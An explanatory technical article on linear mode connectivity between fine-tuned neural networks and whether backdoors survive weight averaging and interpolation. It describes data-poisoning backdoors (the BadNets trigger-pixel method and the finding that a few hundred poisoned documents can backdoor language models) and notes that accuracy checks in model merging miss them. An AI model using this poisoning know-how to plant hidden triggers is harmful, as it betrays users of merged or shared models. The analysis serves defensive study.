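# Linear Mode Connectivity Between Fine-Tuned Models and the Persistence of Backdoors Along the Path

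## Weight interpolation, backdoors and the question that joins them

Two trained neural networks have linear mode connectivity if mixing their weights in any proportion produces a network that performs about as well as the originals. This property is common among models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained starting point, and the practice of averaging such models into one depends on it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary tests contain no triggers, so a mixture can do well on them whether or not it still has a backdoor from one of the original models.

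### Mixing weights and mixing outputs

A neural network is a function f(x, θ) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output, such as a score for each of ten classes. The weights θ are a list of numbers, often millions or billions of them. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's values by some of these weights, adds others, and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples.

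Training from random weights is expensive, so many developers start from a model that someone has already trained on a large, general dataset, a stage called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) defines it as training that starts from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. Two people who fine-tune the same model with different data, settings or random seeds get two lists of weights with the same length and layout, so they can add the lists number by number.

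There are two ways to combine such a pair. An ensemble runs both models on the same input and averages their outputs, ½f(x, θ_A) + ½f(x, θ_B). Weight averaging runs one new model whose weights are the average of the two, f(x, ½θ_A + ½θ_B). Running an ensemble of k models takes k times as much computation as running a single model, while running the weight-averaged model takes no more than running a single one. The two methods can have similar accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, 72 times on the ImageNet photograph collection. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, the ensemble 81.19% and the plain average of all the weights 79.97%.

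The arithmetic does not guarantee this closeness. For example, models A and B are both networks with one input and two hidden units, f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x). Model A has w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), so f(x) = x for every x. Model B has the same two units in the other order, with w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), so it computes the same function. The average of their outputs is still x, but every averaged weight is zero, so the averaged model outputs 0 for every input. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes the general form of this problem and the remedy of reordering one network's units to match the other's before mixing.

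Interpolation between large networks also fails when they share no pre-trained start. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained copies of several image classifiers from identical random weights, changing only the order and random augmentation of the training images. For all but the smallest network, error on the straight line between two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of models from the same ImageNet weights and found no such rise, because the shared start keeps both models in the same region of weight space.

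### The linear path and the loss barrier

The linear path between two models of the same architecture is the set of mixtures

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, for α from 0 to 1.

At α = 0 the mixture is model A, at α = 1 it is model B, and at α = 0.5 it is their average. When only one of the two models has a backdoor, θ_B is that model and α is the backdoor share, meaning that model's weight in the mixture.

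The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this path exceeds a straight-line interpolation of the two endpoint losses:

B = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B) ].

Suppose someone measures the loss at five points and gets the invented values in the second column.

| α | Loss on the path | Straight line between the endpoint losses | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
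| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The barrier is at least 0.04, the value measured at the midpoint. A higher peak could lie between two measured points, which is why Frankle and colleagues sampled 30 evenly spaced values of α.

Papers differ in what they subtract. The formula above matches the one in *FedGuCci* (2024). Frankle and colleagues use error instead of loss, and subtract the mean of the two endpoint errors from the highest error on the path. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) does the same with loss, for endpoints whose losses are about equal. The choice matters little when the endpoints are well matched, but subtracting the mean can mislead when one is weaker. For the numbers in the table, it would give 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, nearly all of it because model B is worse than model A.

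Two models are linearly mode connected on a dataset when the linear path between them has no substantial barrier on that dataset. The threshold for "substantial" is a convention, and Frankle and colleagues treat an error increase below 2% as no barrier. Performance can still vary along the path between connected models. In the table, the loss doubles from one end to the other. Kiss and colleagues found small gains close to the endpoints of straight paths between image classifiers that they had trained from different random starts and then aligned by reordering units. Mixing in a tenth of the other model raised the accuracy of their widest reported networks by 0.18 percentage points on average.

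A basin is a region of weight space in which straight lines of low loss join trained models. Neyshabur and colleagues define it formally as a convex region where the loss stays close to its average and rises just outside. They require straight lines because earlier work had found that low-loss curves connect practically any two good solutions, so a basin defined by curves would exclude very little. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise states that independently trained models generally need a curve to connect them, while linear connectivity typically requires shared early training or a reordering of units.

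Curves also differ from lines in that their two endpoints don't fully determine them. As Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a curved path also depends on the data used to find it, which matters a great deal for backdoors. A common choice is the quadratic curve (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_C + t²θ_B, where t marks the position along the path and θ_C is a third set of weights, trained on that data, that bends the path to one side.

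### Backdoors and how to measure them

The standard way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a label they chose. Then they retrained the network on the enlarged set. A network trained this way learns to classify digits, but also to give the attacker's label (the target class) whenever the pixel (the trigger) is present.

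Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. Error on unaltered images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and was sometimes slightly lower. On triggered images, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. A user who checked a downloaded model on ordinary test images would see nothing wrong. The same attack worked on a detector of US traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the detector labelled over 90% of the altered stop signs as speed limits.

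Large language models are open to the same kind of attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents can backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, a partner in that study, notes that the experiments used simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, so the figure may not apply to more elaborate ones.

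Backdoored models are evaluated on clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. An ASR slightly above zero does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because a model without one sometimes predicts the target class by mistake. ASR is also inflated if the triggered test set includes images that truly belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, even a model that has no backdoor and classifies every image correctly would then have an ASR of 10%.

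Both numbers can be measured for any set of weights, including every mixture on a path. The ASR curve plots attack success rate against position on the path. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured such curves on straight paths between a backdoored image classifier and versions of it that they had purified, meaning tuned or pruned to lower the ASR. Their graphs plot 1 − ASR, so higher values mean the attack succeeds less often. Their coefficient t is the purified model's share of the mixture, so the backdoored model's share α is 1 − t.

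### Two claims about one path

The barrier used to measure connectivity is nearly always computed from the loss on clean data. Whether a backdoor persists depends on how the same mixtures θ(α) behave on triggered inputs, and the definition of the clean-data barrier puts no limit on their ASR. The question is therefore how the ASR changes as α goes from 0 to 1 when two models are linearly connected on clean data and at least one of them has a backdoor.

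The invented numbers below describe four pairs of models with the same clean accuracy at every position. All figures are percentages.

| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, identical for all four pairs | 94 | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| ASR, both endpoints backdoored, attack works throughout | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| ASR, both endpoints backdoored, attack fails in the middle | 99 | 35 | 4 | 40 | 99 |
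| ASR, only θ_B backdoored, attack grows steadily | 1 | 20 | 55 | 85 | 99 |
| ASR, only θ_B backdoored, attack stays low until near the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 99 |

Averaging any of these pairs gives a model with 93% clean accuracy, but the attack succeeds on that model 98%, 4%, 55% or 2% of the time, depending on the pair. The clean measurements are the same for every pair, so they can't predict the averaged model's ASR. The ASRs of both endpoints aren't enough to predict it either, as the two pairs with backdoors at both ends show.

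Lubana and colleagues similarly examine one path on several altered versions of a dataset, and call two models mechanistically connected only if the path has no barrier on any of them. Their alterations involve cues such as a small box whose position gives away the correct label, which they use as a stand-in for the shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data. They did not study backdoors in that setup, but a triggered test set is another altered dataset, so the same method applies. If the loss on triggered images uses the attacker's labels, a path without a barrier between two backdoored models means that the backdoor survives all along it, whereas low loss on the true labels means that the backdoor is gone.

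A backdoor can weaken while clean accuracy holds, at least on a curved path between models. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) took two classifiers trained separately on the same poisoned images, a tenth of which carried a trigger in the bottom right corner. The two models had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, and attack success rates (ASRs) of 99.9% and 98%. They then fitted a quadratic curve between the models using 2,500 clean images. A tenth of the way along it, clean accuracy was 88% and the ASR had dropped to 1.1%. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) describes a similar effect on a curve between a compromised model and a reordered copy of it, where fitting on clean data alone increases the loss on poisoned samples. Neither result is much evidence about straight lines between models fine-tuned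 from the same pre-trained model, because both curves could bend and were fitted only on clean data.

### Who mixes models, and what they check

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and traces long family trees of models fine-tuned from common ancestors. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that models made by supervised fine-tuning account for 21% of the site's downloads. People routinely combine these models. One experiment in *Model Merging* (2026) uses 27 downloaded models, all fine-tuned from the language model Mistral-7B, because merging works only if the models lie in one basin. A shared base makes the merged model usable, but it doesn't ensure that the people who did the fine-tuning are trustworthy, and *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) warns that a merged model may inherit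 a backdoor from a single contributor.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend a "greedy soup", which adds models to the average one at a time and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. This standard check is a sensible guard against models from another basin, but it does not help much against backdoors. A backdoored model with good clean accuracy would pass it, because the held-out images carry no trigger.

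Partly rolling back a fine-tuned model raises the same issue with only two models. Fine-tuning can make a model less reliable on data unlike its new training set, and *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics* examines a common remedy, interpolating between the fine-tuned and pre-trained models. If a user keeps 30% of a backdoored fine-tuned model, α is 0.3, and whether the attack still works there depends on the shape of the ASR curve. If the backdoor was instead in the pre-trained model and fine-tuning had weakened it, rolling back would increase α and could restore the attack.

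## Why models fine-tuned from one start are often linearly connected

Experiments, rather than a proof, support the claim that models fine-tuned from the same weights can be averaged. The first, in 2018, used networks that had no common starting weights and needed curves to connect them. Later experiments found the conditions under which a straight line is enough.

### Curved paths between separately trained networks

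Researchers knew that the loss is usually high on the straight line between two separately trained networks, which suggested that good solutions were isolated. Two groups independently found low-loss paths that avoid this region. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights and joined each pair with a quadratic curve. To fit the curve, they repeatedly picked a random position on it, computed the loss of the network there, and adjusted the curve's middle control point to reduce that loss. The table gives some of their test errors, in percent, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

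| Network and dataset | Trained endpoints | Worst point on the straight line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9–7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.6–5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.5–4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.4–29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

Random guessing gives an error of 90% with ten classes and 99% with a hundred, so the worst mixtures of two VGG-16 networks were no better than guessing. Error along the curves stayed within two percentage points of the error at the endpoints. The curves were also not very long, and the one for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 1.55 times the length of the straight line.

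The networks along these curves can also make different predictions on individual inputs, even when accuracy is nearly constant along the path. Garipov and colleagues combined the outputs of one endpoint of a ResNet-164 curve with those of a network 40% of the way along. This ensemble was as accurate as an ensemble of the two endpoints, which would not happen if the two networks it combined made the same predictions.

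Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from computational chemistry to find low-loss paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained ones, then moved each intermediate network in the direction that reduced its loss, but only at right angles to the chain. They added more networks where the loss between neighbours stayed high. They tested ten networks of each architecture, all trained from different random starts. For the deep architectures, the peak test error on the resulting curved paths was on average at most 0.5 percentage points above the endpoints on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points above on CIFAR-100. Shallow networks had larger rises, up to 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

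Draxler and colleagues also give a small example in which a curved path between two networks avoids errors that a straight one makes. A network with two hidden neurons, P and Q, can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Swapping P and Q leaves the function unchanged, but every path from one arrangement to the other misclassifies at least one of the four possible inputs. Adding a third neuron allows a path with no errors, though it has several turns. The third neuron first becomes a copy of Q, so Q can change into a copy of P without affecting the output. Then P can change into what Q used to be, and the third neuron's outgoing weight can go to zero.

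### Splitting one training run in two

These curves show that low-loss solutions are connected, but not when the straight line between them also has low loss. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order and augmentation of the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two finished networks. When they split at k = 0, only the smallest network gave connected copies. Later splits gave smaller barriers, and splits made after an early point in training gave none.

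| Network | Dataset | Point after which the copies stay linearly connected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether a later split helps only because it leaves the copies less time to drift apart. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, they gave the copies a full-length training run after every split and restarted the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the shorter training time was not the reason. This version is also quite close to fine-tuning, because both copies start a complete new training run from weights that already contain something useful.

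The thresholds in the table are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split tested. The same pair of networks can therefore be linearly connected on one dataset and not on another, even when both contain ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Fine-tuning from pre-trained weights

Neyshabur and colleagues made the comparison directly for fine-tuning, using ResNet-50 networks and four target datasets of 50,000 training images each. One dataset contained chest X-rays, and the others contained photographs, clip art and quick drawings of the same 345 kinds of object. For each dataset, they fine-tuned two copies of a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained two more networks from random weights.

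They found no barrier between the fine-tuned copies, and some mixtures did slightly better than both endpoints. The straight line between the networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier. On the three object datasets, they repeated the random-weight runs with both networks starting from the same random weights, which made the barriers only slightly smaller. A shared start was therefore not enough to remove the barrier in these experiments, and it mattered that the start had already been trained.

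Fine-tuned networks stayed connected even when their training data differed. Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of a network fine-tuned on clip art with those of one fine-tuned on photographs, then tested the mixtures on clip art. Accuracy rose in the middle of the straight line between the two networks. They found the same with other pairs of domains and concluded that these networks lie in one basin. A poisoned model and a clean one also have different training data, so this result suggests that mixing them would preserve ordinary accuracy.

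### Language models and adapters

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) ran similar experiments on text in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5-base, a pre-trained language model, and tested 24 evenly spaced mixtures on the straight line between each pair. One task was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Performance did not drop along the line when the two copies saw the training data in different orders. Connectivity was also generally good when they added different random noise to each copy's pre-trained weights before fine-tuning. Two copies fine-tuned on non-overlapping halves of MNLI were still connected, so the connection does not depend on both models memorising the same examples. Qin and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a significant drop because they considered their results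 clear enough without one.

When the two copies were fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task, performance on each dataset changed almost steadily along the line and did not fall below the worse endpoint. When the tasks differed, a model fine-tuned on MNLI was close to chance at judging whether a film review is positive, and a model fine-tuned on film reviews was close to chance on MNLI. Qin and colleagues call pairs fine-tuned on different tasks disconnected. This differs from the definition based on barriers, because a model that was never trained for a task will do badly on it wherever it lies in weight space.

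To see when connectivity appears, they also pre-trained another language model, RoBERTa-base, from scratch and saved it at intervals. From each saved version, they fine-tuned two copies on MNLI with different initialisations. Connectivity on the straight line improved as pre-training went on, and versions with more than 6,250 steps showed no drop along the line. They estimate that 6,250 steps took almost 5% of the computation used for BERT, an earlier model of the same kind. Similarly, in image classifiers, a fairly small share of training was enough to make later runs land in the same basin.

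Linear connectivity was weaker for adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a model whose other weights stay fixed. In these experiments they made up 2.38% of the parameters. When two adapters started from the same random weights and differed only in data order, performance dropped slightly along the straight line between them. When they started from different random weights, the drop was large, even though the surrounding pre-trained model was identical. A fitted quadratic curve still joined the adapters without a significant drop. Qin and colleagues suggest that having more trainable parameters may improve connectivity. Another possible explanation, given the effect of the starting weights, is that adapters with different starting weights have no common start in the part of the model that training changes.

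More recent models have also been mixed successfully. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) interpolated between language models that answer directly and related "thinking" models that write out long reasoning first. One pair was Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training that Qwen model further. The table gives percentage accuracy at five points on the straight line. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, including the AIME 2024 competition problems, which are also shown in the last row.

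| Share of the thinking model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B pair, average | 78.4 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| 7B pair, average | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 67.3 |
| 7B pair, AIME 2024 only | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

Both averages rise fairly smoothly, and the Qwen3 mixture with a 0.7 share beats both of its endpoints. In the last row, a straight line between the endpoint accuracies would give about 32% at the midpoint, but the mixture reached 20%. AIME is a small test, so some of that gap may be noise, but it shows that an average over benchmarks can hide a dip on one of them.

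### Short distances and low curvature

One proposed reason for linear connectivity is that fine-tuning does not move the weights very far. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the weights of trained networks. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, and two networks trained from random weights were 822 apart. On photographs, the distances were 193 and 815.

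Distance matters in combination with curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends along the line. Let D = θ_B − θ_A and let g(α) be the loss at θ(α). The second derivative of g is

g″(α) = DᵀH(α)D,

where H(α) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, at position α on the path. A barrier requires the loss to bend downwards somewhere, as it does at the top of a hill. Suppose the loss is smooth and its curvature is never below −κ in any direction at any point of the path, for some κ ≥ 0. Then g″(α) is never below −κ‖D‖², and the loss barrier B satisfies

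B ≤ κ‖D‖² / 8.

To see why, we can subtract both the straight line between the endpoint losses and κ‖D‖²α(1 − α)/2 from g(α). The remainder is convex and zero at both ends, so it cannot be positive in between. The excess loss at α is therefore at most κ‖D‖²α(1 − α)/2, which never exceeds κ‖D‖²/8 because α(1 − α) is at most 1/4.

Because the distance is squared, the clip art distances would make the bound about 21 times larger for networks trained from random weights than for fine-tuned ones, if κ were the same for both. But distance does not fully explain the barriers. On the chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks were 200 apart and those trained from random weights were 255 apart, which would make the bound only 1.6 times larger. Yet only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier. The fine-tuned X-ray networks had also moved about a fifth further from their starting weights than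 the others had from theirs.

This suggests that the loss is flatter around pre-trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as evidence that pre-training guides later training to a flat basin. However, Qin and colleagues found that connectivity became worse when they trained one endpoint for longer and left the other unchanged, and that the distance between endpoints grew with training. κ also depends on the dataset, so the loss on triggered images has its own κ.

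### The order of the neurons

Another explanation is based on permutation symmetry. As in the two-unit example earlier, reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights does not change what the network computes. A layer with 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ equivalent orderings. Nothing makes two networks trained from different random weights end up with matching orders, so averaging them mixes neurons that have unrelated functions.

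The remedy mentioned earlier, reordering one network before mixing, works one layer at a time. For each hidden layer, a matching algorithm pairs every neuron in network A with a neuron in network B so that their weights or activations are as similar as possible overall. It then reorders B's neurons to match and reorders the next layer's incoming weights in the same way. This moves B to a different point in weight space, so the straight line from A to B passes through different mixtures.

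Models fine-tuned from the same weights start with their neurons in the same order, and small changes are unlikely to undo this match. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) tested this directly in language models by applying a matching method to the neurons within each attention head (a component that relates words in the input to one another) across separate fine-tuning runs. The best match it found left every neuron in place. Some of the fine-tuned models were still in different basins, so having neurons in the same order does not always produce a connection.

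The copies that Frankle and colleagues trained from identical random weights also began with matching neurons, but most ended up disconnected. Either the match broke down during training or the networks came to differ in other ways. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) compared image classifiers fine-tuned from two pre-trained starts, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on a tenth of it. Reordering the neurons of a model fine-tuned from the weaker start still left mild barriers between it and a model fine-tuned from the stronger one. When the researchers instead transferred the first model's fine-tuning changes to the stronger start and fine-tuned a little more, the result landed in nearly the same basin as the model fine-tuned there directly. Sharing pre-trained weights therefore gave a better connection than matching neuron order alone.

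Adapters can reintroduce the mismatch. A low-rank adapter, a common type for large language models, leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. Reversing the sign of both B and A leaves BA unchanged, so an adapter with B and A gives the same fine-tuned model as one with −B and −A. Averaging the thin matrices of these two adapters gives zero and erases the fine-tuning, while averaging their products gives BA. Whether two such models are linearly connected can therefore depend on whether the interpolation uses the adapter's factors or the complete weights. This may also partly explain why adapters with different random starts connected so poorly in the T5 experiments, although those adapters were of another type and Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

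### Does a shared start guarantee connectivity?

Yang and colleagues present linear connectivity as a guarantee. In their appendix, they state a theorem, which they attribute to Neyshabur and colleagues, that any two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model remain in the same basin, even if the tasks or training settings differ. Their corollary is that the two models are linearly connected. In the proof, they describe a basin as a connected region of low loss and argue that the straight line between the models stays inside it, "assuming 𝓑 is approximately convex in the local neighborhood", where 𝓑 is the basin.

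The corollary depends almost entirely on that assumption. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the basin is convex and has low loss throughout, the conclusion follows, but then saying that both models are in the same basin assumes what the corollary was meant to prove. If the basin is connected but not convex, the conclusion doesn't follow. The curves that Garipov and colleagues found lie in connected regions of low loss, yet error on the straight lines between their ends reaches as much as 99%.

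The theorem is also stronger than the evidence in its source. Neyshabur and colleagues defined a basin as a convex set, but they did not prove that fine-tuned models always share one. They measured ResNet-50 networks on a few image datasets and estimated the extent of each basin by following the line through two fine-tuned networks past both ends. On the photographs, the average error along the line was 21.1%, and the error at a typical point differed from that by only 0.4 percentage points. These measurements are good evidence about those lines, but little evidence about the many other directions in a space with millions of dimensions, or about other models and training settings.

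The theorem as worded has no condition on how long pre-training lasted or how far fine-tuning moves the weights, but the experiments suggest that both matter. RoBERTa versions from early in pre-training were also pre-trained models, yet pairs fine-tuned from them showed a drop on the straight line. Those pairs also had different initialisations, so they are not an exact counterexample, but they make an unconditional guarantee hard to believe. The curvature bound above gives a guarantee only if κ is known along the whole path, and measuring the loss at a few dozen mixtures is much easier than finding κ.

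Yang and colleagues also use a looser definition of connectivity, comparing the loss on the path with the higher endpoint loss instead of a straight line between the two endpoint losses. If the endpoint losses are 0.20 and 0.40, a midpoint loss of 0.40 is no barrier under their definition but a barrier of at least 0.10 under the one used here. The endpoint losses of their 7B pair are similarly uneven.

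The other evidence is that the weights of the Instruct and Thinking models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Two models will score close to 1 if each has changed only slightly, relative to the size of the weights, from the same start, whatever those changes do to the loss. Even at 0.99, two lists of equal length ‖θ‖ are √(2 × 0.01) × ‖θ‖ apart, or about 14% of that length. Whether the loss stays low over such a distance depends on its curvature, which cosine similarity does not measure.

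## When fine-tuned models are not linearly connected, and what that says about how they work

Text classifiers provide some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning from the same pre-trained model does not guarantee linear connectivity. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found that copies of one language model, fine-tuned on the same data, can end up in separate basins, and that models in different basins tend to use different shortcuts. Lubana and colleagues studied this link between basins and shortcuts in image classifiers, using a shortcut they planted themselves. Both studies mainly examine what can be inferred when there is a barrier between two models. There is much weaker evidence about what can be inferred when there is no barrier, which matters more for backdoors.

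### Text classifiers in separate basins

Juneja and colleagues compared models fine-tuned from the same version of BERT on three tasks. For each task, they used an ordinary test set and a second one in which patterns found in the training data don't hold.

| Task | Models | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | HANS, sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer |
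| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 100 | PAWS-QQP, questions with their words rearranged |
| CoLA: is a sentence acceptable English? | 48 | Sentences from linguistics papers not used in training |

The MNLI and QQP models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. The CoLA models differed only in data order.

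They evaluated mixtures at intervals of 0.1 on the straight line between each pair of models, using 512 random examples. They then measured what they call the convexity gap, the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the line, instead of the barrier for the whole line. For example, suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. The barrier between the endpoints is zero, because the loss never rises above 0.50. But the loss at the third point is 0.10 higher than at the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.10. Finally, they used a clustering algorithm to group models with small gaps between them.

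On MNLI, this gave a large group and a group of 12. Models were well connected within each group, but the straight lines between the groups had barriers. Juneja and colleagues plot these barriers without stating their heights. If the other 88 models are all in the large group, about a fifth of randomly chosen pairs would have one model from each group, so a study that tested only a few pairs could easily miss the split.

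The groups scored similarly on ordinary data, but some of their scores on the second test sets were quite different. In the table, F1 combines the share of duplicates a model finds with the share of its claimed duplicates that are real. The CoLA scores are correlations between predictions and correct labels.

| Task | Test | Larger group, mean | Smaller group, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
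| MNLI | HANS word-overlap accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Correlation on new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The HANS word-overlap test includes pairs like "The nurse called the driver" and "The driver called the nurse". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. The correct answer to every pair in this part of the test is "no", so random guessing would score 50%. Both groups of models scored below that, and those in the smaller group almost always made this mistake.

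The smaller group tended to do better on a different part of HANS, where the second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first. For example, "Unless the train is late, we will eat at home" does not imply "The train is late". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller group treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. This reversal is good evidence that the models in the smaller group are not just worse overall.

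The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, the groups differ by only 0.012 on the rearranged questions, and ordinary F1 separates the groups more cleanly. On CoLA, the smaller group is a single model, which had the best score on the new sources but is weak evidence for a general pattern.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues also checked whether the sharpness of the loss around each model could explain the MNLI results. Sharpness predicted word-overlap accuracy poorly, with an absolute correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for a model's position relative to the two groups. On QQP, they followed the models through the later part of training. Some models near the boundary moved towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved further in.

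These groups do not appear in every kind of fine-tuning. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, showed no clear groups on MNLI. The groups also mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, likely because the runs then began full fine-tuning from more similar weights. Both results suggest that separate basins depend on the pre-training and fine-tuning method as well as the task.

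They also joined models from the two MNLI groups with curved paths. Along these curves, the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, but the loss on the word-overlap test peaked in places. Along the straight lines, the ordinary loss peaked, with no matching peak in the word-overlap loss. So ordinary loss can be a poor predictor of how a mixture behaves on unusual inputs, even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

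Much larger barriers can appear after longer training on specialised data. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found that the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the straight lines between Qwen2.5-1.5B and two models made by continuing its pre-training, one for code and one for mathematics. A rise of 6.7 nats means the typical probability given to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 800. Variants made by ordinary post-training, such as training to follow instructions, mostly stayed connected to their base models, although the loss rose by about 2.7 nats along one Llama-3.2-1B path.

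### A definition of mechanistic similarity

Juneja and colleagues inferred how models work from existing tests. Lubana and colleagues instead define this formally, in terms of changes to the input. They treat each image as produced by separate factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if it does not increase the model's loss on the dataset.

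Let 𝒜 be a chosen set of interventions and I(θ) the subset to which the model with weights θ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar if

I(θ_A) = I(θ_B).

Suppose model A recognises cows by their shape and model B recognises them by the grass behind them. Changing the background increases B's loss but not A's, so the models are mechanistically dissimilar, even if they are equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

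The definition of mechanistic similarity depends on which interventions are in 𝒜. A clean model is invariant to adding the trigger and a backdoored model is not, so the two count as different if 𝒜 includes that intervention. Otherwise, they can count as similar. The definition also ignores how a model fails. Two backdoored models with the same trigger but different target classes both lose accuracy when the trigger appears, so they could be mechanistically similar while predicting different classes. The definition is therefore useful for testing whether a model relies on a known feature, but less useful for finding an unknown backdoor.

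### Image classifiers with a planted cue

To control which features their models used, Lubana and colleagues added cues to the training images. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, both the box's position and its colour depended on the class. A third dataset, Dominoes, joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing whose category corresponded to the image's class. These cues are easier to learn than the objects, so a network trained with them tends to use them.

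They tested each network on images with the cue, without it, and with the cue in a random position. They also kept the cue but replaced the underlying image. A network that still gives the cue's label in this last test relies on the cue, because the object no longer matches that label.

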